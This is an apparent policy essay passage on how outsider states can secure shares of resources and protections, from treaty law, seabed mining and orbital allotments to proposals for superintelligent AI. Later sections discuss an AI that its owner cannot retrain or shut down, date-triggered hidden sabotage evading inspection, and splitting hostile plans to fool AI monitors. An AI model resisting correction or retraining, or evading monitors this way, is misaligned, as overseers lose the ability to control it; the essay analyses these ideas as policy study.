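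Under Article 37, the powers normally need C's consent to change an obligation it has accepted. But they can withdraw a right without C's consent, unless C can establish that they meant it to be irrevocable. So C should want the treaty to state plainly that nobody can cancel its share without its agreement.

Switzerland won a similar dispute before the Convention existed. After Napoleon's defeat, the European powers created customs-free zones in France, next to Geneva. France later claimed that the Treaty of Versailles, which Switzerland hadn't signed, had abolished the zones, and moved its customs posts to the border. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Versailles couldn't take away Switzerland's rights, and France had to move the posts back. Switzerland was a rich neighbour, and France had agreed to go to court.

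These rules protect C less than they seem to. Deal X, in which the powers put their heavy industry upwind of C, imposes no obligation on C, so Article 34 doesn't forbid it. A treaty that divided the resources of space between two powers wouldn't require anything of Malawi either. C might have a complaint under other law, such as the rules on cross-border pollution, but that complaint wouldn't depend on the Convention. The Convention also applies only to treaties between states, so it doesn't cover a deal between two AI companies, and the Kurds, who have no state of their own, don't count as a third state under it.

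Article 34 also helps any power that refuses to join a treaty. If 170 countries agree to give C a share of something, a power that stayed out can say it never consented. The United States has taken that position on the deep seabed.

### The deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the ocean floor beyond national waters as the common property of humanity. Lumps of metal called *nodules*, rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on parts of it, several kilometres down. Only a few industrial countries could hope to collect them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) adopted Pardo's principle for the seabed outside any country's jurisdiction, which it calls the Area. Article 136 reads: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind."

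The convention turned this principle into a definite share, using the method by which one child cuts a cake and the other chooses:

1. A company that wants to explore applies for an area large enough for two mines.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data for both.
3. The International Seabed Authority, which the convention set up in Jamaica, chooses one part and reserves it for developing countries or for a mining company of its own, the Enterprise.
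4. The applicant gets the other part.

If the applicant divides the area into parts worth 60 and 40, the Authority can take the part worth 60, so the applicant does best by making the parts equal in value. Developing countries get a surveyed site without paying for the survey ships or having to out-negotiate anyone. This makes the method attractive to outsiders facing a much better negotiator, although a superintelligent applicant might still cheat by hiding what it knew about one of the parts.

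The original terms went further, requiring miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise, limiting production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and making member states help finance the Enterprise's first mine. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. By 1994 enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but most of those able to mine the seabed or pay for the Authority had not ratified.

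Developing countries therefore accepted a second agreement in July 1994. It removed the compulsory technology sales, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and it guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. The reserved areas survived in a weaker form. A company that had given up an area got the first chance to develop it jointly with the Enterprise, and could eventually apply for it if the Enterprise did nothing. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. The concessions were probably worth making, since a share in a system without miners or money would have brought developing countries very little.

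Nobody has yet mined the Area commercially, so no developing country has received a share of any profits. Some have found partners for their reserved sites. Nauru, by then free of Australian trusteeship and nearly out of phosphate, sponsored a mining company in 2011, and Tonga sponsored another the next year. Both companies now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Nauru had no ships and little money, but it could ask for payment because a foreign company couldn't use a reserved site without a developing country as its sponsor. China, which counts as a developing country under these rules, also got a reserved site, for a state-owned company.

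The Metals Company has since found a way to do without a sponsor. It turned to Washington because the International Seabed Authority still hadn't finished its rules for mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed permits under a 1980 US law, and the company applied within days. Its first mining application covered roughly the site that Nauru had sponsored. According to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), the US government claims the right to license its citizens to mine in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or sailing.

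American officials then made the process faster. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, let companies apply for exploration and mining together, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026). The company's new application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of seabed, up from 25,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. A second application, for exploration only, covers about 122,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Malawi. Another company, Deep Sea Minerals, cleared an early stage of the same process in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

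Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expects NOAA to decide on its mining permit by mid-December. Two conservation groups have sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application without first letting the public see the studies behind it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Their case is based on American transparency rules and doesn't concern developing countries' share, which the American permit system doesn't include.

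Many governments argue that the common heritage principle has become customary law, which binds even countries that never signed the convention. No court can easily make the United States accept that. The convention's members have some practical leverage, because it forbids them to recognise mining rights acquired outside its system. The Metals Company has tested its processing at a plant in Japan, which is a member. If Japan and other industrial members refused to handle the metal, mining it under an American permit would be less profitable. But those members would have to give up a new source of nickel and cobalt for the sake of countries that can't do much for them in return.

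### Reserved places in orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites that are too close together on the same frequencies interfere, which limits how many can share this *geostationary* orbit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, normally gives priority to whoever registers first. Developing countries feared that the best positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. Each country has one vote in the ITU.

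In 1988 the members adopted a plan, now Appendix 30B of the ITU's Radio Regulations, that gives each country an *allotment*. This consists of a position in the ring, 800 megahertz of bandwidth and a service area limited to the country's own territory (ITU, 2023). Countries that joined after 1988 have had to apply separately for an allotment.

A country can leave its allotment unused indefinitely. To use it, the country must first convert it into an *assignment*, a registered right to transmit that is protected against later systems, according to ITU guidance. In the meantime, other operators can register *additional systems* in the same bands if they don't interfere too much with anyone's allotment, or if the affected country agrees.

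Few countries have used their allotments. By May 2023, according to the tables in the ITU report, ten governments, none of them African, had converted at least one: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Foggia and Mendas give a rosier impression in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*, writing that "many countries" have converted theirs. Both are engineers at Eutelsat, a European satellite operator that makes heavy use of these bands. The register listed 126 networks in the higher of the plan's two sets of frequencies. France had registered 28 of them, including 12 for Eutelsat, and Russia 19. Africa's only two belonged to a regional organisation, RASCOM.

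A satellite costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a lot to spend on serving only Malawi. The plan also assumes ground dishes 2.7 or 5.5 metres across, much larger than the ones people now use. Because the service area stops at the border, a country can't easily rent its allotment to a foreign company that wants to cover a whole region. Tonga made money from orbital positions by using the ordinary first-come system instead. Around 1990 it applied for 16 positions, kept six after other countries protested, and rented them to foreign operators.

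Some allotments have lost much of their value to interference, though no one has formally taken them away. The plan calls for a signal at least 21 decibels above all the interference combined, or about 126 times as strong. In the higher frequencies, Malawi's worst figure was minus 9 decibels, meaning the interference was eight times as strong as its signal. In Burundi the two were about equal. These figures are calculated from registered satellite networks, some of which may never have been launched. Malawi's lower frequencies still met the standard, and the ITU found that most allotments hadn't suffered much.

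In the higher frequencies, the ITU identified *implicit agreement* as the cause of the damage to 23 allotments, ten of them African. Under this rule, a government that didn't answer a request in time counted as having agreed to the interference. Rich countries such as Germany and Denmark were also affected, but a large telecoms ministry can keep up with technical filings from around the world much better than a small one. A rented AI could have helped Malawi a great deal, since the work is mostly reading and calculation. ITU rules say that the plan's procedures "shall in no way prevent" a country from using its allotment, but a government that relied on this would have to deal with systems already transmitting.

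The members have repaired some of the damage. Since a 2023 conference in Dubai, interference beyond the permitted level has required the affected country's explicit agreement, according to ITU. The conference also gave 41 countries, including Malawi, new positions under an older plan for broadcasting satellites, because interference had spoiled their original ones. Poor countries had the votes to ask for this, and the big operators didn't give up much by granting it.

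The plan has been less useful to latecomers. In 2023, Palestine and fourteen member states, including South Sudan, Croatia and Timor-Leste, still had no allotment, and the ITU warned that free places were becoming harder to find. The satellite business has also been moving to low orbits, where SpaceX's Starlink uses thousands of satellites and no country has a reserved share. Similarly, if the powers promised outsiders a share of today's most valuable resource, superintelligent AIs might soon make some other resource more valuable.

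### Two guarantees of security

Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed in 1839 that Belgium, which had broken away from the Netherlands, would be "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State". Each power had a reason to keep the others out of Belgium, because its coast faces England and its plains offer an easy route for an army between Germany and Paris.

The guarantee of Belgian neutrality held in its first serious test, when France and Prussia went to war in 1870. Britain got each of them to sign a new treaty, under which Britain would side with one if the other's army entered Belgium. Neither army entered, but both were fighting along their common border and had little need of Belgian roads.

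By 1914 that border had strong French fortifications, and the German army planned to go around them. On 2 August Germany demanded free passage through Belgium, which refused, and two days later German troops invaded. The German chancellor admitted to parliament that this broke international law, and complained to the British ambassador that Britain was going to war over "a scrap of paper". Britain went to war that night. It had reasons besides the treaty, including its ties to France and its fear of a German navy on the Channel, and historians disagree about how much the treaty mattered. The treaty probably helped a divided cabinet to agree.

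Germany, one of the guarantors, broke the promise, and other guarantors fought to enforce it. German soldiers killed more than 5,000 civilians in the first few months, and Germany deported about 120,000 Belgians for forced labour during four years of occupation. The Belgians got their country back in 1918. Still, the guarantee had lasted 75 years, during which Belgium became one of the richest countries in Europe.

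Ukraine received a much weaker promise. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow controlled their use. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in return for reactor fuel and other help. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to "refrain from the threat or use of force" against Ukraine. They also agreed to consult if questions arose, and to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons. American lawyers had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have suggested a duty to fight.

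Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum, and the American and British foreign ministers met its foreign minister in Paris. The Russian foreign minister was in the city that day but didn't attend. Russia has since claimed that the memorandum only required it not to use nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions, and after the full invasion of 2022 they also sent large quantities of arms, but they didn't send troops to fight. They had kept their own promises, which required very little. Ukraine survived as a state mainly because its army fought and other countries chose to supply it.

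Belgium and Ukraine both signed the documents that were supposed to protect them, so the problem wasn't the weak legal position of a state that isn't party to an agreement.

### How often allies keep their word

Beyond famous cases such as Belgium and Ukraine, political scientists have tried to measure how often states honour their military alliances in wartime. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) put the rate at about 75 percent. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a rate of 50 percent overall, with 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds used updated data and different coding rules in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025) and found a rate of about two-thirds over two centuries.

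The range is wide partly because researchers have to judge which wars a treaty covers and how much help is enough. The kind of promise also matters. In the 2018 data, states kept 78 percent of their promises to stay neutral but only 41 percent of those to defend an ally. Staying out of a war is usually much easier than joining one. Nieman and Gibler found that allies were more likely to break their commitments in more dangerous surroundings. After accounting for this, they found that democracies were no more reliable than other governments.

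These figures don't measure the chance that a typical alliance would hold, because enemies choose which ones to test. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are solid and 20 are shaky. If enemies attack members of two solid alliances and ten shaky ones, and only the solid ones hold, researchers will record a rate of 17 percent even though 80 percent of all the alliances were solid. So the low rate since 1945 is compatible with NATO being very reliable. But most allies in these studies had something to offer in return, such as troops or bases. An outsider with nothing to offer should probably expect a rate below the average.

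### A share of vaccines promised before the next pandemic

In 2021 poor countries had no enforceable claim on Covid vaccines. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025 by the World Health Assembly, is meant to settle the shares in advance. Manufacturers that join its scheme would aim to give the World Health Organization rapid access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, as they produce them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. The world made about 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine in 2021. If every manufacturer had taken part in such a scheme, 20 percent would have been 2.2 billion doses, slightly more than the COVAX sharing scheme's target for that year.

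In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Indonesia had shown in 2007 that samples give a country leverage. It stopped sending bird-flu samples to the WHO because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a scheme for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts promising some of their future production.

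The new scheme still lacks the annex that would make it work. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to the statement reposted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, and they missed the original deadline of May 2026. In July, developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access would make it very hard to collect anything from a company that had used a sequence. Researchers can design a vaccine from a sequence alone, so a country that shares one with anonymous users gives up most of its leverage.

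In September, delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an article from the advocacy group Third World Network, that several saw no reason to rush. As of 13 November, the negotiators aimed to finish by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so the scheme might also have to operate without the government most able to stop American manufacturers from exporting.

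Despite the frustrating delay, poor countries are better off negotiating now than during an outbreak. Rich governments don't yet know which country will have the samples or which company will have the best vaccine. Once they do, their own voters will be waiting for each dose they promise to other countries.

### Why some promises held and others failed

Belgium is the clearest comparison. Prussia respected its neutrality in 1870 and Germany violated it in 1914, although the same treaty applied and Britain threatened war both times. The main change was that respecting Belgian neutrality had become a much greater military disadvantage for Germany. The ITU's plan has mostly survived because leaving a place in orbit for Malawi is little burden on the large operators.

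In the running example, each power gives up 2 by sparing C. If a power would lose 5 in trust by breaking its promise, it keeps the promise. If sparing C later means giving up 20, the same power breaks the promise unless somebody adds a penalty of at least 15. In 1914, Germany faced the large penalty of war with Britain, but it expected a quick victory and invaded Belgium anyway. An outsider needs a strong party that wants the promise kept and threatens a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking it. The United States and Britain wanted Russia to keep its promise to Ukraine, but not enough to fight a nuclear power over it.

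Whether a promise holds also depends on whether someone has to make a new decision to carry it out. Under the seabed convention, the Authority sets aside half of every new site as part of the application, so the set-aside doesn't depend on a company's generosity. The Budapest Memorandum left nearly everything to what three governments would decide in a crisis. But automatic rules can hurt a weak state if the default is against it. Under the ITU's procedure, Malawi lost protection because it failed to answer a letter. AIs that enforce a treaty might make many more promises automatic, and whoever wrote their instructions would choose the defaults.

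Weak parties did better when they could withhold something until the other side delivered. Ukraine handed over the nuclear warheads on its territory by 1996, but the promises it got in return had to be kept indefinitely. It couldn't have fired the warheads without Moscow's codes, so keeping them might not have helped much. Indonesia still had its flu virus samples while it bargained for a share of vaccines. Nauru's leverage was its sponsorship of seabed mining, which is worth much less now that Washington offers permits without a sponsor.

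## Shares and protections promised before superintelligence exists

Rich governments can promise vaccines more easily before an outbreak, because they don't yet know who will need what. Promises about superintelligent AI may also be easier to make before it exists. No government can be sure today that it will end up with a superintelligent AI, so each has a selfish reason to want decent terms for those without one.

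### Why contenders might agree before the race is decided

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both countries to prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

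Suppose each contender values a share at its square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. A contender with a 20 percent chance of winning everything values the race at 0.2 × √1 = 0.2. A guaranteed 4 percent is also worth √0.04 = 0.2, so it accepts any guaranteed share above that. A contender with an 80 percent chance values the race at 0.8 and accepts anything above 64 percent. Together they need 68 percent, which leaves 32 percent to divide. The Nash bargaining solution would give the weaker contender about 18 percent of the total and the stronger about 82 percent.

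If the two contenders valued shares in proportion to size, they would demand 20 and 80 percent, and neither could gain from a deal. Overconfidence can have the same effect. If the weaker contender put its chance of winning at 60 percent while the stronger still believed it had an 80 percent chance, they would need shares of 36 and 64 percent, which would again leave no gain from a deal.

The contenders also have less to bargain over as the outcome becomes clearer. If one wins with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the amount left to divide is 2p(1 − p). That is half of the total at even odds, less than 10 percent at 95 to 5, and zero when the winner is certain.

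A country with no chance of winning would welcome any share, but it is a null player, meaning it adds nothing to this deal, because the contenders can divide everything without it. They could set aside 10 percent for outsiders, take 17 and 73 percent themselves, and both still be better off than if they raced, but the argument provides no reason for them to do so.

Countries would have a reason to promise each other equal shares if nobody knew who the contenders would be. Suppose 100 countries each had a 1 percent chance of ending up with everything, and each valued additional resources less the more it had. If having everything were worth 1, that chance would be worth 0.01, while an equal share could be worth 0.1, so all of them should agree to share equally. Few governments can think of themselves this way in late 2026. Malawi, for example, can't imagine itself a contender, though Canada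 still might.

Individuals inside a leading country may know less about their prospects. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who could take over, those people will work to keep that option open.

Outsiders who can withhold chips, data-centre sites or military bases could demand a place in the deal. AI researchers have some leverage too, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could refuse as a group to work for developers that cross certain lines. Researchers would lose most of that influence once AI could do their research.

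People and countries with no part in the bargaining depend on the powers to include them on principle. A power that is already promising to respect China's sovereignty could promise to respect every country's. The general promise is easier to defend in public, and it would cover countries such as Malawi.

### An offer that waits for victory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would have the United States wait before offering its adversaries a deal. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that an American-led alliance of democracies should first build a lead of perhaps two years. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it should offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and other adversaries and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules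 and limits on who may build such an AI.

The United States would still have a selfish reason to make this offer, because a desperate rival might try to sabotage its AI programme or start a war. But that reason weakens as American defences improve. Aschenbrenner expects that a country with superintelligence could destroy even another country's nuclear deterrent. The rival could then do little if the United States went back on the offer. Malawi couldn't sabotage anything, so it would depend on American goodwill from the start.

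Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier safety treaty is "fanciful", because a lead of months might be decisive and either side could gain it by cheating. This is a serious objection to a promise to stop racing, but a weaker one to a promise to share afterwards, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. The difficulty with a promise to share is making sure the winner keeps it.

As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes, supporters of this approach don't count on winning, and they take China seriously as a contender. By the square-root calculation, a government unsure of winning should want guarantees now, while it still has something to offer in exchange. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) argues that cooperating with China would serve American interests much better than treating it as an adversary.

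MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a lead could be useful because the leader could slow down at the most dangerous moments. They suggest that its rivals might agree to let it stay ahead if it credibly promised to share power and benefits with them. They admit that making such a promise credible is very hard, though AI itself might help.

### An AI that refuses to attack other nations

One way to make the promise credible is to build it into the AI. In Forethought's plan for middle powers, Tom Davidson proposes a superintelligent AI that refuses to help the United States attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty.

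An American president could still order an invasion, but the AI that planned operations, flew the drones and ran the arms factories would refuse to carry it out, as human soldiers sometimes do.

This might require little sacrifice from the United States, which could still become as rich as it liked and would face less danger of attacks on its data centres or threats of nuclear war. Davidson also suggests a stronger version, in which the AI ensures that other countries keep equal access to frontier AI. Washington would find that harder to accept because it would have to share the source of its lead.

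The main difficulty is that the AI's owner can change its mind. The United States could retrain the AI, switch it off or train a more powerful one without the restriction. Congress could pass a law requiring any of these, and if the AI resisted, the armed forces could destroy the data centres it ran on. The promise is fully binding only if all these attempts would fail. Davidson concludes that the United States would have to hand military and political power to the AI permanently, which he concedes might seem insane to Americans.

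Davidson thinks the realistic path is a gradual transfer of control, with no clear point after which humans couldn't take it back. Outsiders would then have trouble deciding when they could safely give up their leverage. Waiting is also risky, because the United States would be pulling further ahead. He wants middle powers to start pushing now for openness about the rules that govern AI inside the US government, and for military AI that obeys international law.

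A promise that the owner could break with some effort would still be worth having. Retraining the AI to break the promise would cause delays and alarm the owner's rivals. Like the penalties that protect a treaty, these consequences would deter the owner unless it had a lot to gain. Even then, outsiders might notice the retraining and have some time to respond.

It's also hard to say what the AI should refuse to do. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition had to attack Iraqi forces to free it. An AI with a rule against helping to attack another country couldn't have helped the coalition. If the rule allows an exception for defending third countries, the AI has to decide who the aggressor is, and its owner will often claim to be the defender.

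The rule would also leave many harms untouched. Deal X, with its heavy industry upwind of C, isn't an attack, and neither is claiming most of the resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country could come to dominate all others by claiming those resources, without fighting or making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

### Checking what the AI would do

Published rules for an AI's behaviour could help governments make treaties. If each country knew how the other's AI would act in almost any situation, it could judge how threatening that AI was. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that this works only if inspectors can confirm that the AI follows the rules.

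Inspectors could watch the training and test the finished AI, but they might still miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, such as sabotage triggered by a date. Even an honest AI doesn't help much if its owner has another hidden elsewhere. Davidson says verifying his promise would be less like checking a technical property than like predicting "who would win this civil war".

Allies could also ask for the right to inspect what the owner feeds to the AI and to block instructions that threaten them. They could do this without understanding how the AI works inside, but they would have to read so much material, much of it secret, that only another AI could get through it in time. The owner could also split a hostile plan into tasks that look harmless, such as requesting a map of Malawi's electricity grid and, separately, a schedule of cargo flights.

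MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI diplomats that could negotiate using both sides' secrets, report only the final deal and then forget the rest. An AI inspector could similarly tell outsiders only whether it had found a violation. The owner would have to trust it to forget everything else. Outsiders would have to trust it not to lie for the owner and know that no instructions bypassed it.

A large middle power could employ people who understand these systems, while most poor countries would have to rely on someone else's inspectors. But if the restriction protected every country alike, Malawi would benefit from Japan's inspections, as long as Japan didn't quietly accept an exception that left Malawi unprotected.

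### AI that follows the law

Developers could avoid writing a new rule for each danger by building *law-following AI*, which refuses to break the law for whoever it serves. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2025 law review article, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

An outsider's main concern is whose law the AI follows. The American order that cut foreigners off from two Claude models in June relied on American export controls, so an AI that obeyed American law would presumably have helped enforce the order. A government can also change its own laws, but it usually needs other governments' consent to change international law.

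*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes AI agents that would carry out their principals' instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. The paper presents these agents as a way for states to commit themselves to agreements, because current proposals for AI treaties may require monitoring that governments find unacceptable, and because governments or "lawless" AIs could exploit loopholes.

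The UN Charter forbids the use of force against any state's territory or independence, so an AI that followed it would protect Malawi as well as Japan. But the Charter also allows self-defence, which Russia claimed when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The AI would therefore have to reject its own government's account when that account was false. An AI that accepted Russia's account would have helped with the invasion while believing it was following the Charter.

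A treaty-following AI also doesn't help an outsider that the treaty leaves out. If two powers agree to divide space between themselves, their AIs will carry out the division. Even if the treaty promises C a share, the AIs would follow any later amendment that took it away, unless their owners had built them to reject changes made without C's consent. Building them that way again raises the problem of an AI that its owner can't retrain.

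### What AI developers promise now

Two leading companies already publish rules that bear on seizing power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic also forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026).

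In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to never letting people use its models for genocide, war crimes, persecution or mass surveillance. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI adds that it doesn't want the benefits or control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few".

These rules would protect outsiders from some of the worst things an owner might order. Claude should refuse if a future Leopold told it to organise forced labour. But the AI has to use a lot of judgement to decide what counts as "illegitimate". If two recognised governments sign and ratify deal X, an AI could reasonably regard it as legitimate, since nobody has staged a coup or broken a law. Neither company promises that its AI will give foreigners a share of anything or look after them when powers negotiate lawfully.

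The companies can also rewrite the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic hasn't made the document hard to amend, and he thinks it is much too early to do so. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) objects that calling it a constitution may obscure who holds power over the AI. A national constitution limits the government partly because courts and voters can enforce it, but foreign outsiders have no comparable way to enforce Anthropic's.

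Anthropic has deliberately kept the ability to correct Claude. It asks Claude to prioritize safety, which here mainly means not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and retrain it. This is sensible while nobody can be sure an AI's values are good. But Davidson's proposal needs an AI that can permanently bind the people who could retrain it, and an AI that accepts retraining can't do that.

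Governments can also put pressure on the companies. According to Davidson, the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that nobody use its AI for legal mass surveillance. The company's stand was encouraging for anyone hoping that developers will resist their governments, but it was defending Americans. Anthropic objected to surveillance inside the United States and said that it supported lawful intelligence work abroad.

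### Promised shares of the wealth

An AI can leave other countries alone without making them richer. Several proposals would give people outside the leading powers a share of what superintelligence produces.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | An AI company that has signed | A fund for humanity at large | Profits above a set share of world output | Courts, as they would a contract |
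| OpenAI Foundation's stake (2025) | OpenAI's other shareholders | Causes the foundation chooses | Ownership now, and more shares if the price rises over tenfold after 15 years | US corporate law and two states' attorneys general |
| Open global investment (2025) | An AI company, from its profits | Anyone who buys its shares | The company's success | Corporate law and the host government |
| Universal basic compute (2024) | Owners of AI computing power | Every person | Not specified | Not specified |
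| Limits on claims in space (2025) | Whoever could claim first | Potentially all countries | A set condition, such as the size of the space economy | Members of a treaty |

O'Keefe had earlier led the team that proposed the Windfall Clause. A company would sign it while enormous profits were still unlikely, and pay only if it earned them. In the team's illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on any above that.

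World output is now roughly $117 trillion. A company whose annual profit equaled 5 percent of that would owe about $950 billion a year, or $115 for each person alive, which is around a fifth of the average income in Malawi. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $132 billion in 2025, so it would have crossed the lowest threshold and owed about $150 million.

Signing costs little early on because no company knows whether it will ever have to pay, and the same uncertainty makes an early deal between contenders possible. For a company with a 1 percent chance of owing a trillion dollars, the expected cost is $10 billion. At a 50 percent chance it is $500 billion, and the company's investors will fight it. A company can also avoid paying under a rule based on profit by spending everything it earns on more data centres, which makes it more powerful. No leading AI developer is known to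 have signed the clause. A non-profit called the Windfall Trust now studies how a universal safety net could work, but it has no such pledge from any of them.

OpenAI made a stronger commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. Anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company, whose mission was to benefit humanity. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if their price rises enough. This stake has already made the foundation extremely rich, and it plans to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's dangers.

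If OpenAI made ordinary profits, the foundation's new stake could be worth more than the old arrangement. But if the company became worth as much as today's entire economy, the old limit would have sent most of that to the non-profit, while a 26 percent stake leaves most of it with other shareholders. The change therefore weakened the promise in the case outsiders should care about most. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for the change, but Malawians had no say in it, although OpenAI says it serves humanity.

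Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That could become a very large sum, but the founders own only a small part of the company, and they will choose who benefits.

### Owning part of the AI or its computers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The companies would operate under ordinary corporate law and any rules their host government added. This could spread the wealth much more widely than a project owned by the US government, and it would give foreign investors a reason to want the companies to succeed rather than sabotage them. The model is more practical than most alternatives because it needs no new world institution.

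But if countries have to buy their shares in an AI company, those shares go to the countries that can pay. Norway's government has about $2 trillion in savings and could buy a large stake. If Malawi spent its entire national income for a year, it could buy about 1 percent of a company worth a trillion dollars, and it would have nothing left for food. A donor could buy shares for poor countries now, which would cost far less than buying them after the company had become central to the world economy.

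Small shareholders also have little control. If a company doubled its shares to pay for new data centres, and Malawi couldn't afford to buy any of the new ones, Malawi's 1 percent stake would fall to half a percent. The host government could also tax the company heavily, take it over or forbid foreigners to own it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in response to the invasion of Ukraine. They had good reasons, but they also showed how easily a government can block foreigners' access to property under its control.

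Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that people might receive computing power instead of cash, an idea he called *universal basic compute*. Everyone would get a share of a future AI's capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. Malawi has about 22 million people, or 0.27 percent of the world's population. If half of all AI computing power were divided equally among the world's people, Malawians would together get 0.13 percent of the total, many times what they have now.

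They could pool their slices to run schools, design crops or advise their negotiators. But most of the chips would probably sit in American and Chinese data centres, and the slices might run only the owner's AI, so Malawi would face the same risks as if it rented an AI. Poor families would also have good reason to sell their slices to pay for food or rent. Selling would make them richer, but the computing power would end up with whoever could pay most.

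### Who gets the resources in space

Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A right to 1 percent of the Sun's output would give outsiders about 20 million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Existing law doesn't guarantee outsiders a share of the resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to claim territory there, but leaves unclear who may keep what they dig up. Under the Moon Agreement of 1979, the Moon and its resources are the common heritage of mankind, and members must set up a system for sharing the resources fairly once mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty countries belong, and the United States, China and Russia aren't among them. Since 2015, American law has let US citizens own the resources they extract in space.

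MacAskill and Moorhouse propose restricting claims to space resources before those claims become valuable. A treaty could ban owning or using the resources, or require UN approval first. The limits might be temporary, or apply only once an agreed condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent the size of Earth's. They expected governments to negotiate important new space agreements by around 2027, so there may soon be an opportunity to adopt such limits.

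The treaty would need to settle the shares in advance, because negotiations that started only once its condition was met would finish too late. An industry that started at 1 percent of the size of the Earth's economy and doubled every month would match it in about seven months, while the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate. A pause would give outsiders time to ask for a share, but it would not entitle them to anything in particular.

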